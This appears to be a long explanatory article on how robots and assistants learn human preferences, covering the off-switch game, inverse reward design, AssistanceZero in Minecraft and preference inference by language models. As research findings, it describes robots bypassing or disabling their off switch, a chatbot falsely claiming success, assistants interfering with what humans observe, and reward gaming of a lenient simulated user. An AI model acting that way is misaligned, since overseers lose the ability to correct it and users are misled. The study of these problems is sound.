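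A third group of 12 people, ten of them with technical backgrounds, corrected the arm during four tasks. In two tasks it carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. When it lacked the feature, its path was significantly closer to the intended one than with the earlier method (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two methods did about equally well. Participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes, but didn't find the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because a robot that learns nothing from a push to straighten the cup will still hold it crooked next time.

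### Teaching the missing feature

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, go on to the second part of Russell's proposal. Their robot works as follows:

1. Someone pushes the arm, and the robot estimates β.
2. If β is above a threshold, the robot adjusts its existing weights.
3. If β is below the threshold, it asks her for examples of whatever it is missing.
4. It trains a small neural network to compute the new feature from these examples.
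5. It adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, then returns to the original push and uses it to adjust the weight.

The examples are a new kind of human input called feature traces. To teach the robot about the laptop, a person starts with the arm directly above it and moves the arm away until she is comfortable with the distance, without having to give any numbers. The robot treats the feature as stronger at each point on the trace than at any later point, and learns from these pairs with the same Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use. It allows for mistakes, and it usually treats all traces as starting at the same high value and ending at the same low one. Ten traces of 39 points each provide 7,500 training examples.

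Someone familiar with the algorithm gave the robot ten traces for each of six test features. The robot learned most of the features well, even at positions far from the traces. It learned only the rough shape of the hardest one, which penalised hitting either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, passing between them. The researchers also compared learning from feature traces with an IRL system that trained a neural network on complete demonstrations. Feature traces gave a more accurate reward function with every amount of data they tried.

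Twelve people who didn't know the algorithm then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces per feature. All had technical backgrounds. Their features were somewhat less accurate than the experts', but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). These features still led to better reward functions than IRL learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. But the researchers told these people which features to teach. Someone who pushes a robot away by instinct may not know what bothered her, and a feature such as comfort would be hard to demonstrate by moving a robot arm.

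Even so, this is a small working example of the robot Russell described. It detects that its list of features is incomplete, asks for help and extends the list. It can add only features it can compute from its inputs, which are 27 numbers giving the positions of its joints and nearby objects, and the orientation of its hand. If Harriet pushed the arm because its motor was too loud, no number of traces would help, because the inputs don't include sound. The robot also depends on her to intervene. It could learn about the colour of the sky only if it had a sensor for it and somebody objected in time.

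### Language models that propose features

A person who can physically correct a robot can usually also tell it what is wrong. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a journal version of the feature-trace method, people still had to teach each feature by moving the robot's arm. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) presents ALGAE, a system in which a language model names the missing feature and IRL then estimates its weight.

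ALGAE only adds features, so its list can fill up with irrelevant ones. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, which can also broaden a feature or remove one. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds a feature for distance from the laptop, broadens it to distance from electronics, and removes an irrelevant feature about a bowl. The language model also writes the code that computes each new feature. The robot then uses demonstrations to learn how much each feature matters.

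The researchers tested each method in simulated navigation tasks, each of which began with a different fault in the robot's list of features. They scored the methods from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best.

| Method | A feature is missing | A feature is too narrow | The list needs all three kinds of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Start with a long list and remove features | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
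| Language model rewrites the list in one step | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Twelve participants also typed corrections to a simulated arm and rated FLEX significantly better than ALGAE at understanding what they meant. But the researchers chose the preferences and showed participants the path to aim for. A language model could also easily guess these preferences, such as keeping a lit candle away from paper towels. FLEX's developers acknowledge that it fails when preferences are personal or counterintuitive, and ALGAE has a similar limitation.

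This changes which preferences are hard to learn. Most people want a blue sky, so a language model could probably suggest that feature before anyone had to object. It is less likely to suggest that Harriet treasures a chipped mug that looks like rubbish. If she tells FLEX to be careful with the mug, FLEX can add the mug as a feature, but it may wrongly broaden the feature to all crockery. FLEX also keeps only the language model's best guess at the list of features, so it has no measure of how uncertain that guess is.

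Other recent systems use language models at different stages. *GRACE* (2025) uses one to search for reward functions that explain a set of demonstrations. The functions are written as code, so people can read what the system has learned. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to mark which parts of a situation matter for an instruction and to clarify ambiguous instructions.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with features that the robot already represents but whose importance to people is unclear from the demonstrations. If people always hold the cup at the same height, height probably matters to them. If the cup's distance from the laptop varies widely, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on something else. The robot names the unclear feature in words and asks for demonstrations that address it. This improved the learned reward significantly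 more than asking for demonstrations at random.

### The price of a flexible prior

Another approach is to let the reward be almost any function of the situation from the start. Statisticians call such methods nonparametric, because the number of quantities they can learn grows with the data. Bobu and colleagues cite one such method, by Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim (2013), that constructs yes-or-no features as it learns.

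A common tool for this is a Gaussian process, which is a prior over whole functions. It doesn't need a list of features, but it does need a rule for how similar the rewards of two situations are likely to be. A typical rule is

correlation = exp(−distance² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how far a lesson learned in one place carries over to others. Suppose the robot somehow learns exactly how much Harriet minds a cup at one point above her laptop. With ℓ = 30 cm, this removes about 90% of its uncertainty (measured as variance) about a point 10 cm away. With ℓ = 5 cm, it removes less than 2%. A small ℓ lets the robot represent very particular preferences, but it has to learn them almost point by point. In practice it needs even more data than this suggests, because it sees only her choices and not the rewards behind them.

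The problem gets worse as the number of inputs rises. If each of the 27 numbers in the robot-arm experiments could be only high or low, there would be 134 million combinations. Feature traces avoid most of this problem because a person shows the robot which direction matters. The neural network trained on complete demonstrations didn't have this help, and adding demonstrations, up to the ten the researchers collected, didn't consistently make its reward function more accurate.

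A more flexible hypothesis space also makes errors harder to detect. A robot with three features quickly encounters a push that none of them explains, but a robot that can consider almost any reward function will nearly always find one that fits. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues call this a fundamental problem that only more, and more varied, data can reduce. They suggest that a robot could start with a small hypothesis space and move to a larger one when β is low under every hypothesis. This seems a sensible compromise, and it resembles Russell's idea of trying complicated explanations only after the simple ones fail.

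### Lava, and rewards that nobody tested

In all these cases, the robot discovers a gap because someone behaves in a way it can't explain. It gets no such warning if the gap concerns something that has never come up. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem using the lava example that Shah discussed. An engineer, Alice, writes a reward function that sends the robot to the gold quickly and favours dirt paths over grass. The function doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that follows it literally drives straight into the lava.

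Inverse reward design treats what Alice wrote as evidence about what she wanted. It assumes that she chose a reward function that works well in the places she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over true rewards. The training environment contained no lava, so a reward function that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour there. What she wrote therefore leaves the robot's beliefs about lava unchanged from its prior. The robot does become more confident that she prefers dirt to grass, because that preference affected its route in training.

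The same reasoning applies to sensors. If two sensors always agreed in training about where the target was, Alice's reward function might mention only one of them. When they later disagree, the robot treats her choice of sensor as unreliable and heads for a target on which both agree.

But the robot can still drive into the lava even if it knows that it is uncertain. In an invented example, the gold is worth 20 and each step on dirt is worth −1. The route around the lava takes nine steps on dirt, so it is worth 11. The direct route takes three steps on dirt and two on lava, and the robot thinks lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 per step. The direct route is therefore worth −3, 17 or 37. The average is 17, which is more than 11, so a robot that maximises average value takes the direct route.

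Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add risk-averse planning. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes one way to do this, which is to choose the route with the best worst case. Here, that route goes around the lava. In the original experiments, risk-averse planning did substantially better than taking the written reward literally, and it worked even when the designer had built no lava detector and the robot had only raw sensor readings. The drawback, as in Rohin Shah's pot-of-gold example, is that the robot also avoids good things it hasn't seen before. If it could ask Alice about lava, it would get 11, 17 or 37 depending on her answer, or about 21.7 on average, so asking would be worthwhile if it reduced the robot's reward by less than 4.7.

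### The off switch

People need to be able to correct a robot whose beliefs about their preferences are wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot would let them. The robot has a plan that is worth U to a person, but it doesn't know U. It can carry out the plan without consulting her, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or tell her the plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

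If she allows the plan exactly when U is positive, waiting is never worse than the other two options. The gain over the better of them is the smaller of

E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)

The first quantity is what the robot would lose by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. In Russell's hotel example they are 18 and 8, so waiting gains 8. This result depends on the human's decision carrying information about U. If lightning were just as likely as the human to switch the robot off, but struck regardless of the plan's value, the robot would have no reason to leave itself exposed to it.

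The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain or the person less reliable. In the example below, the robot's belief about the value of its plan is normally distributed with a mean of 10. The last column assumes that the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time.

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Chance it gives to the plan being bad | Gain from waiting, flawless person | Gain from waiting, 5% errors |
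|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 37% | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 16% | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.04 | −0.46 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | −0.50 |

In the third row, the robot still assigns a 2% chance to its plan being bad, but it bypasses her to avoid the risk that she stops a good plan by mistake. People would sometimes want this, as in Russell's example of a two-year-old in a self-driving car.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the earlier analysis to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that five statistics determine the robot's choice. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) examine several other flaws in human reasoning. They again find that the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

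Every number in the table comes from the robot's beliefs, which is the basis of Ryan Carey's objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. Suppose the plan is really worth −40, but the robot's prior leaves out whatever makes it bad, so the robot believes it is worth 10, give or take 5. When Harriet reaches for the switch, the robot will expect her to be mistaken, so it has a reason to disable the switch. The robot arm that mistook people's concern for their own bodies for concern about the laptop shows how a robot could learn such a belief from real people.

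A larger hypothesis space helps with Carey's objection, but not with Yudkowsky's "problem of fully updated deference", which concerns robots that have nothing left to learn. *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, a review by a researcher who spent two summers at Russell's research centre, points out that this problem remains even if the true preferences are in the robot's hypothesis space. Like Shah, the reviewer allows that the problem may be harmless if the robot learns those preferences correctly. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour can't guarantee that it will.

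Hadfield-Menell and colleagues partly answer this in a footnote. A robot that knew exactly what Harriet wanted might still lack a fact she knows. For example, it may know how much she likes soup but not that the pan has a loose handle, so it would still have a reason to let her stop it. This seems right, though the reason weakens as the robot gets better at discovering such facts itself.

The reviewer prefers a different design, in which the robot predicts how highly a person would rate each possible action if she thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. The reviewer hopes that errors in these predictions would make the robot less useful without making it act against her interests. A commenter replied that the robot would still have to learn what she would conclude after thinking at length, which may be just as hard.

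Detecting misspecification could keep a robot open to correction for longer, because β can fall even when the posterior over preferences has settled on one answer. This depends on how the robot responds to a low β. If it concludes that Harriet is unreliable, it has less reason to listen to her under the off-switch calculation. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot might dismiss corrections it can't explain and carry on with its task, which is reasonable for a stray push but dangerous when someone is trying to switch the robot off. They also describe a robot that stops and asks for clarification when β is low under every hypothesis, and a robot in an assistance game would need to do the same.

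## AssistanceZero: an assistant that infers building plans

The cooking robot of Malik and colleagues had only a handful of recipes to choose between. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw, Eli Bronstein and colleagues at Berkeley, including Russell, tried an assistance game with about 10^400 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* describes their assistant, which helps people build houses in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The assistant never sees the plan of the house and has to work it out from what the player does. This is the strongest candidate so far for a working example of CIRL with too many goals to list.

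### The building game

The Minecraft Building Assistance Game takes place in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. Each position holds one of ten block types, including air. A human player and an assistant share the grid, and at every step each can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. There are over 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any moment because players can only reach nearby blocks and can't break air.

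The hidden θ is a complete plan of the house, which the human sees as a transparent blueprint over the game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the edit distance, the smallest number of placements and removals needed to turn the current grid into the plan. An action earns +1 if it brings the grid one step closer to the plan and −1 if it takes the grid one step further away.

The plans come from the CraftAssist dataset, which earlier researchers collected by asking people to build any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of the larger houses to fit the grid and used separate sets of houses for training and testing.

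Some kinds of help require very little knowledge of the plan. Once the player has outlined a foundation, the assistant can dig out the middle, but it needs much more information to add the final decorations. So the assistant can help early on, like the cooking robot that starts with meat because both recipes need it.

There are too many possible goals here to solve the CIRL game exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues fix a model of how the human plays and look for the assistant that works best with that model. This turns the game into a POMDP in which the assistant is the only decision-maker. But the modeled human no longer adapts her strategy to what the assistant needs to learn, and how well the assistant works with real people depends on how accurate the model is.

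### Why ordinary reinforcement learning did almost nothing

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO plays many games and makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. It easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but was no help when it couldn't.

The expected reward for placing a block explains much of this. If the block is right with probability p, placing it earns an average reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half. An untrained assistant is nearly always wrong, so it loses points by building and none by standing still. PPO therefore trains it to stop building long before it can infer the plan.

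The reward is also very noisy. It includes points for the human's actions, which the assistant barely controls, and even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point. A game can last 1,500 steps, which makes it hard to tell which actions helped.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried several ways to improve PPO. They rewarded the assistant only for its own placements and removals, which made it build slightly more. They warn that with this reward the task is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from doing something so that the assistant could do it instead. They also added a training signal for placing the right type of block. The best version built 7% of the house. Training PPO to predict the plan as well didn't improve on this, which suggests that a prediction is of little use to an algorithm that still has to learn by trial and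 error how to use it.

The table shows averages over 1,000 games with a simulated human, using houses that weren't in the training set.

| Assistant | Share of the house finished | Human's placements and removals | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Standard PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

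### Planning with a guess at the house

AssistanceZero is an extension of AlphaZero, an algorithm that plays Go and chess better than any human. AlphaZero simulates possible moves, using the rules of chess to determine what position follows each move and who has won. But in the building game, the next position depends on what the human does, and the value of a move depends on a plan the assistant can't see.

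So AssistanceZero learns to predict both. A neural network with a memory takes in the game so far and produces four outputs:

- for every position in the grid, the probability of each block type in the finished house
- the probability of each action the human might take next
- the probability of each action the assistant might take, which tells the search where to look first
- the total reward still to come

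The assistant then plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching tree of possible futures one simulation at a time. Each simulation works as follows:

1. Choose an action for the assistant.
2. Draw an action for the human from the network's predictions.
3. Work out the new grid, and estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted house plans.
4. Repeat until the simulation reaches a situation it hasn't visited before, then use the network's estimate of the reward from there onwards.
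5. Use the result to update the estimated value of each assistant action along the way.

In step 1, the search picks the action a with the highest value of

Q(h, a) + c × π(a | h) × √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

where h is the history so far. Q is the average result of trying a in earlier simulations, π is the network's probability for a, N(h) is the number of simulations that have passed through h, and N(h, a) is the number of those that chose a. The constant c controls how much to explore. An action that the network suggests gets an early trial, but it needs good results to keep its place. After 100 simulations, the assistant favours the actions the search tried most.

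Suppose the network gives a position a 70% chance of being stone, 20% of being glass and 10% of being air. Placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 on average, so doing so is reasonable. If stone and brick were equally likely, placing either would be worth 0, and the assistant would do better to dig the foundation until the player showed which she was using. The search can discover this kind of plan, which CIRL requires, because it reruns the network after each imagined human action, and the predictions for the whole wall change when she places a brick.

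However, the predictions are only a rough substitute for a full posterior. The network gives separate probabilities for each position, so its output is the same whether a wall could be all stone or all brick, or could mix the two at random. It represents the connection between blocks only through how its predictions change as the game continues. Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much the assistant helped, but not whether blocks predicted with 70% probability were right 70% of the time.

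The network learns from its own simulated games. After each batch, the training algorithm adjusts the network to bring its suggested actions closer to those the search favoured, and its other three outputs closer to what happened. The training program has the real plan, which the assistant couldn't see during the game, so it can correct the network's guesses. Training used about 8 million steps, or roughly 5,500 full-length games.

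The network tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so the researchers penalised it for moving too far from its earlier predictions. Without this penalty, the assistant built 18% of the house instead of 25%. It built nothing useful when the network had no memory. Turning off the tree search after training made no difference, so the search seems to matter mainly for training the network.

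### A model of the builder

If the simulated human played differently from real people, the assistant would learn to misread them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which studies a block-building game with two possible shapes, explains that the robot's beliefs after an action depend on the human's whole strategy. A block on the left is evidence for one shape only if the human would have been less likely to put it there when building the other shape.

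Laidlaw and colleagues built eight human models of three types. Two models learned to build houses by maximising the reward, one using PPO and the other AlphaZero. The PPO model approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three learned to imitate real players from recordings. The last three used piKL, which adds tree search to an imitation model so that the simulated player makes progress but still behaves like a person.

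The recordings covered only 18 games by five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. In half of the games they built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped them without seeing the plan. The best imitation and piKL models used all 18 games.

The researchers scored each model by how much probability it assigned to what real players did next. The table converts these scores into a typical probability (the geometric mean), assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

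| Human model | Typical probability of a real player's next action | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.0005% | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 0.1% | 100% |
| Imitation, all 18 games | 15% | 41% |
| piKL, all 18 games | 14% | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The models that maximised reward built much faster than real players and predicted their actions very poorly. The imitation model predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated over a game, and it finished much less of the house than real players did. The piKL model predicted almost as well and built at about the same speed as real players, partly because the researchers tuned its balance between imitation and planning.

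They then trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with all eight. Assistants trained with the piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the reward-maximising models did worst. This counts against CIRL methods that rely on Boltzmann rationality, at least for long tasks in which people have thousands of possible actions, but it also shows that researchers can do better with only a few hours of recordings.

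The piKL model plans as if the other player will do nothing. It may have learned some cooperative habits from the games with a helper, but unlike the kind of teacher that helped so much in the cooking game, it doesn't choose its actions to make the plan easier to infer. AssistanceZero therefore learns from people who are mainly trying to build a house, which is probably more realistic than expecting them to have worked out how the assistant learns.

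### Learning from one broken block

The project page shows the assistant building the stone walls of a house one block too high. The player breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then helps her break the rest, although nobody programmed it to respond to corrections.

An invented example shows how it can do this. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the walls should be four blocks high and a 30% chance that they should be three. If the right height is three, the chance that the player breaks a top block at this moment is 10%. If the right height is four, she would do so only by mistake, with a probability of 0.5%. After she breaks one, the probability of three is

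0.3 × 0.10 / (0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.005) ≈ 90%

Breaking another top block was worth 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4 before the correction and is worth 2 × 0.9 − 1 = +0.8 after it. The network doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but its training favours predictions close to the answer.

The correction spreads to the whole wall because walls in the training houses usually have level tops. Unlike the robot arm that learned from pushes, AssistanceZero doesn't need a list of features to generalise this way. But it may generalise too far. If a player breaks every second block to make battlements, the assistant could remove the others as well.

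### Sixteen players

The researchers compared the assistant with two others that learned by imitation. The first was similar to a code autocomplete program. It trained on 10,000 simulated games with the plans removed, and acted only when it was confident about what the human would do next. The second started from the first model and learned to copy the experienced player who had helped in the recordings. This is supervised fine-tuning, which developers also use on chatbots before RLHF.

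The piKL human model placed or broke 245 blocks when playing alone. Both imitation assistants saved it only about four or five actions, while AssistanceZero saved it 66 and built about 26% of the house. However, the fine-tuned assistant had only nine games of expert help to copy, whereas AssistanceZero had millions of steps of practice. Laidlaw and colleagues did try 540 combinations of training settings for the fine-tuned assistant, but more recordings of expert help might have improved it.

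The experiments didn't include RLHF. Movements usually make up more than half of an assistant's actions in this game, and a judge can't easily say whether moving left was more helpful than moving up. The results show that an assistance game can beat imitation, but not whether it would beat a version of RLHF adapted to the game.

Sixteen people then took part in a study, each with a different house from the test set. Each built theirs once for practice, then four more times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the fine-tuned assistant, and with an experienced human player who couldn't see the plan. The order varied between participants because people get faster when they build the same house again. The researchers didn't tell participants which assistant they were playing with.

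| Assistant | Average helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | Margin (90% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on expert help | 1.7 | ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | ± 0.4 |
| Experienced human | 4.0 | ± 0.5 |

Participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). They were impressed by how it learned from corrections, and said the fine-tuned assistant didn't help at all. The experienced player had the same information as AssistanceZero and still did clearly better, so watching someone build reveals more about their plan than the algorithm can yet use.

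The study is small, but it tests whether the assistant can help real people, which simulations can't show. The assistant had trained entirely with a simulated human based on five people, and it helped 16 others. It had to keep up with a person building a whole house, whereas the robot in the cooking game's pilot study had to interpret only two turns.

### What 10^400 goals means

The problem is easier than the number of possible houses suggests. If all 10^400 houses were equally likely, with each position independently holding any of the ten block types, seeing one wall would reveal nothing about the next. Each guess would be right one time in ten and worth −0.8 on average, so the best assistant would never guess. It would be in the same position as the robot with unrelated moments in the paperclip example.

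AssistanceZero is useful because real houses have level walls, matching materials and roofs, and it learned these regularities from the dataset without anyone writing them down. A prior learned this way can cover far more than one specified by hand, if there are examples to learn from.

The researchers could treat a finished house as a complete statement of what someone wants, because it records exactly what its builder made. There is no similar dataset of complete human preferences. Training the network also requires comparing its guesses with the true θ thousands of times, which is possible in a simulation but not with a real family's breakfast preferences.

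The test houses also come from the same dataset as the training houses. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore show that the assistant can help with houses it has never seen, but they don't test it on new kinds of houses. The network gives every block type some probability at every position, so it never rules out a house completely. But it wasn't trained to infer unusual patterns, such as walls with a chessboard pattern of stone and glass. A useful further test would be to train the assistant on ordinary houses and then have it help people build ships or mazes.

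The edit distance leaves out other things that players may care about. It counts every block equally, so a missing door is no worse than a missing roof tile. It also gives the assistant full credit for doing the player's work. Someone who enjoys decorating may not want an assistant to finish the roof while she is making the windows, but no setting of θ represents this preference. Players could object by breaking blocks, but the assistant would infer that the plan was different. Russell was worried about this type of gap, and AssistanceZero cannot detect it or add the missing preference.

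*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), which shares an author, Anca Dragan, with the Minecraft paper, criticises methods that train assistants on an inferred reward because they often encourage the assistant to complete tasks on its own. It proposes training an assistant to increase people's ability to bring about the changes they want. The resulting assistant raised a simulated programmer's success rate on difficult coding problems by an average of 192% compared with an assistant trained by supervised fine-tuning. The method avoids inferring the person's goal, but it gives up some of the benefit of knowing it. For example, a player whose walls are too high probably wants them lowered, not just more options for what to do with them.

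A person may also want to learn a skill. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, drop the shared reward for this reason. Their learner tries to fly a simulated racing drone well now, while the coach tries to make her good at flying without help, which can mean letting her crash. In a study of 33 people, learners cut their lap times by 27.9% on average after 40 minutes of coaching, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% with two other coaching methods. One could instead keep the shared reward and include the learner's wish to improve in θ, but a reward that measures only how well the task is going, like the edit distance, can't represent that wish.

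### From houses to chatbots

Laidlaw and colleagues propose using assistance games to train language models. They haven't built the system, but they outline how it could work:

1. Collect a large set of written descriptions of tasks that people might want done. Each description is a possible θ.
2. Give one description to a language model and have it play the user. Fine-tuning on real conversations could make it more realistic.
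3. Train the assistant to talk to this user without seeing the description. Their messages are the actions in the game.
4. When the user ends the conversation, have another language model read the description and judge whether the assistant completed the task.

For coding, the hidden goal could be a set of tests that the finished program has to pass.

An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions, because its reward would depend on how the whole conversation ends rather than on its first answer alone. It would also have less reason to deceive the user. The flight-booking chatbot in the experiments by Williams and colleagues gained approval by falsely claiming success, but a judge who knew that the user wanted a flight and could check the booking system would give it no reward. The proposal depends on the judge being able to check, because a judge that sees only the conversation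 could be fooled as easily as the user.

Even with a perfect judge, assistance games don't always remove the incentive to hide things. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, by Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, proves that when the human and the assistant each see only part of the situation, an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human observes, even if the human plays optimally. This problem doesn't arise in the Minecraft game, where θ is the only thing hidden from either player, but a chatbot with access to files and websites usually sees things that its user doesn't.

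The written tasks would also have to cover what people want. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* that existing assistance games don't suit conversations because they assume a fixed goal from a predefined set. Someone planning a cake may only decide halfway through that it should contain no dairy. Adding more kinds of cake to the dataset wouldn't by itself allow for people who change their minds.

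By October 2026, researchers had tried parts of this approach. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to question simulated users, some patient and some impatient, who have hidden requirements. The training compares several conversations about the same request and favours questions that uncovered more than average, so the model gets little credit for uncovering details it could have guessed.

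The simulated user can be the weak point, just as the human model was in Minecraft. In preliminary experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the simulated user was so cooperative that it revealed the next part of its goal whenever the assistant asked whether there was anything else. The assistant learned to ask this repeatedly and scored well in training, but it failed on harder tasks that required specific questions. The researchers fixed this by training with a stricter simulated user that didn't reward vague questions, then testing with the cooperative one. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) takes another precaution by giving the assistant a model of the user that differs from the simulated user used in tests.

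The company Gensyn has also tried to apply the idea outside the laboratory. It released BlockAssist, an open-source Minecraft assistant that follows the *AssistanceZero* setup, and CodeAssist, which helps people with programming exercises. In CodeAssist, a small model learns when and how to help from the lines a programmer keeps, changes or deletes, while a separate language model writes the code. Gensyn announced CodeAssist as a research prototype, without measurements of how well it worked, and now lists both products as no longer actively maintained.

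## Language models that infer and ask about preferences

AssistanceZero used a dataset of houses to learn what to expect. For everything else that people want, the nearest equivalent is ordinary text, such as hotel reviews, letters of complaint and messages to friends about whether to take a job. A language model learns to predict such text, so it may have learned which preferences are common, which are rare and which tend to go together. That would be the broad but structured prior that the paperclip robot needed.

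This is only a hypothesis, but it has some theory behind it. *Everything Is Prediction* sets out the view that a language model reading a prompt carries out an approximate Bayesian update:

P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(next word | z) × P(z | text so far)

Here z is the hidden "concept" that produced the text, and the sum runs over all possible concepts. If z includes what the writer wants, then a model reading a conversation with Harriet is also updating a posterior over her preferences, although nobody gave it a list of them. According to the article, real models only partly pass tests of this account. For example, the order of the examples a model reads affects its predictions, although under this account it shouldn't.

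The model may instead predict what most people would want and make little use of Harriet's own choices. This is easy to mistake for learning her preferences, because both lead to the same recommendations for anyone with ordinary tastes. Suppose nine in ten travellers want the cheapest flight, the rest want the fastest, and everyone picks the kind they prefer 90% of the time. Harriet picks a fast, expensive flight. A Bayesian learner would now assign equal probabilities to her caring about speed and her caring about price. If she made the same choice again, the probability that she cares about speed would rise to 90%. A model that gives typical answers would keep offering her the cheap flight.

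### Five rounds of flights

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of this test. In each of five rounds, an assistant saw three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommended one. A simulated user then revealed which flight she preferred. For each feature, a user had a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference. This gives 5⁴ = 625 combinations, and the researchers used all but the one with no preference on any feature, for a total of 624 users. After each round, they tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights.

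They compared language models with a program called the Bayesian Assistant. It starts by giving all 624 users equal probability, rules out every user who would have chosen differently from the current user, and recommends the flight that is best on average for those who remain. They also had 720 people act as the assistant for a sample of 48 users. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
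|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most of the models learned little after the first round. The exception was Llama 3 70B, which improved more than the human participants did. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how well newer models that reason at length before answering would do.

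The researchers ran most of the follow-up tests on Gemma, a small model from Google. Neither asking it to think step by step nor giving it 30 rounds instead of five helped much, and its accuracy never rose above 39%. The researchers then had the user ask questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" and calculated the best flight from Gemma's answers. These recommendations were right 48% of the time, so Gemma had learned something about the user that it wasn't using in its own recommendations.

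They also described the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs about the user to Gemma in words. With this help, Gemma should have done nearly as well as the Bayesian Assistant, but it scored 38%. So much of its difficulty was in applying preferences to flights, not only in inferring them. Stronger models may not have this problem. When Ma, Gao and colleagues gave one a list of a user's preferences, it applied the list almost perfectly.

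### Educated guesses as a teacher

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models in two ways on 6,240 conversations, ten for each simulated user. In one, the assistant always recommended the flight the user would choose. In the other, it recommended the flight the Bayesian Assistant would have guessed at that point, which was often wrong in the early rounds. Training took about an hour per model on four high-end GPUs.

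Training on the wrong guesses worked better. The table gives accuracy after five rounds for Gemma, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, in that order.

| Task | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37, 38, 37% | 61, 62, 53% | 76, 75, 68% | 81% (Bayesian Assistant) |
| Hotels | 37, 41, 36% | 53, 56, 48% | 66, 65, 59% | 81% (Bayesian Assistant) |
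| Web shopping | 54, 59, 43% | 61, 63, 66% | 73, 70, 69% | 84, 82, 81% (trained on shopping) |

Three users may have made identical choices so far, yet two would now pick Flight 1 and the third would pick Flight 3. A model trained on correct answers gets the same evidence paired with two different recommendations, and it cannot predict which will follow. The Bayesian Assistant makes the same recommendation all three times, so a model trained on its recommendations can learn how the evidence leads to the answer.

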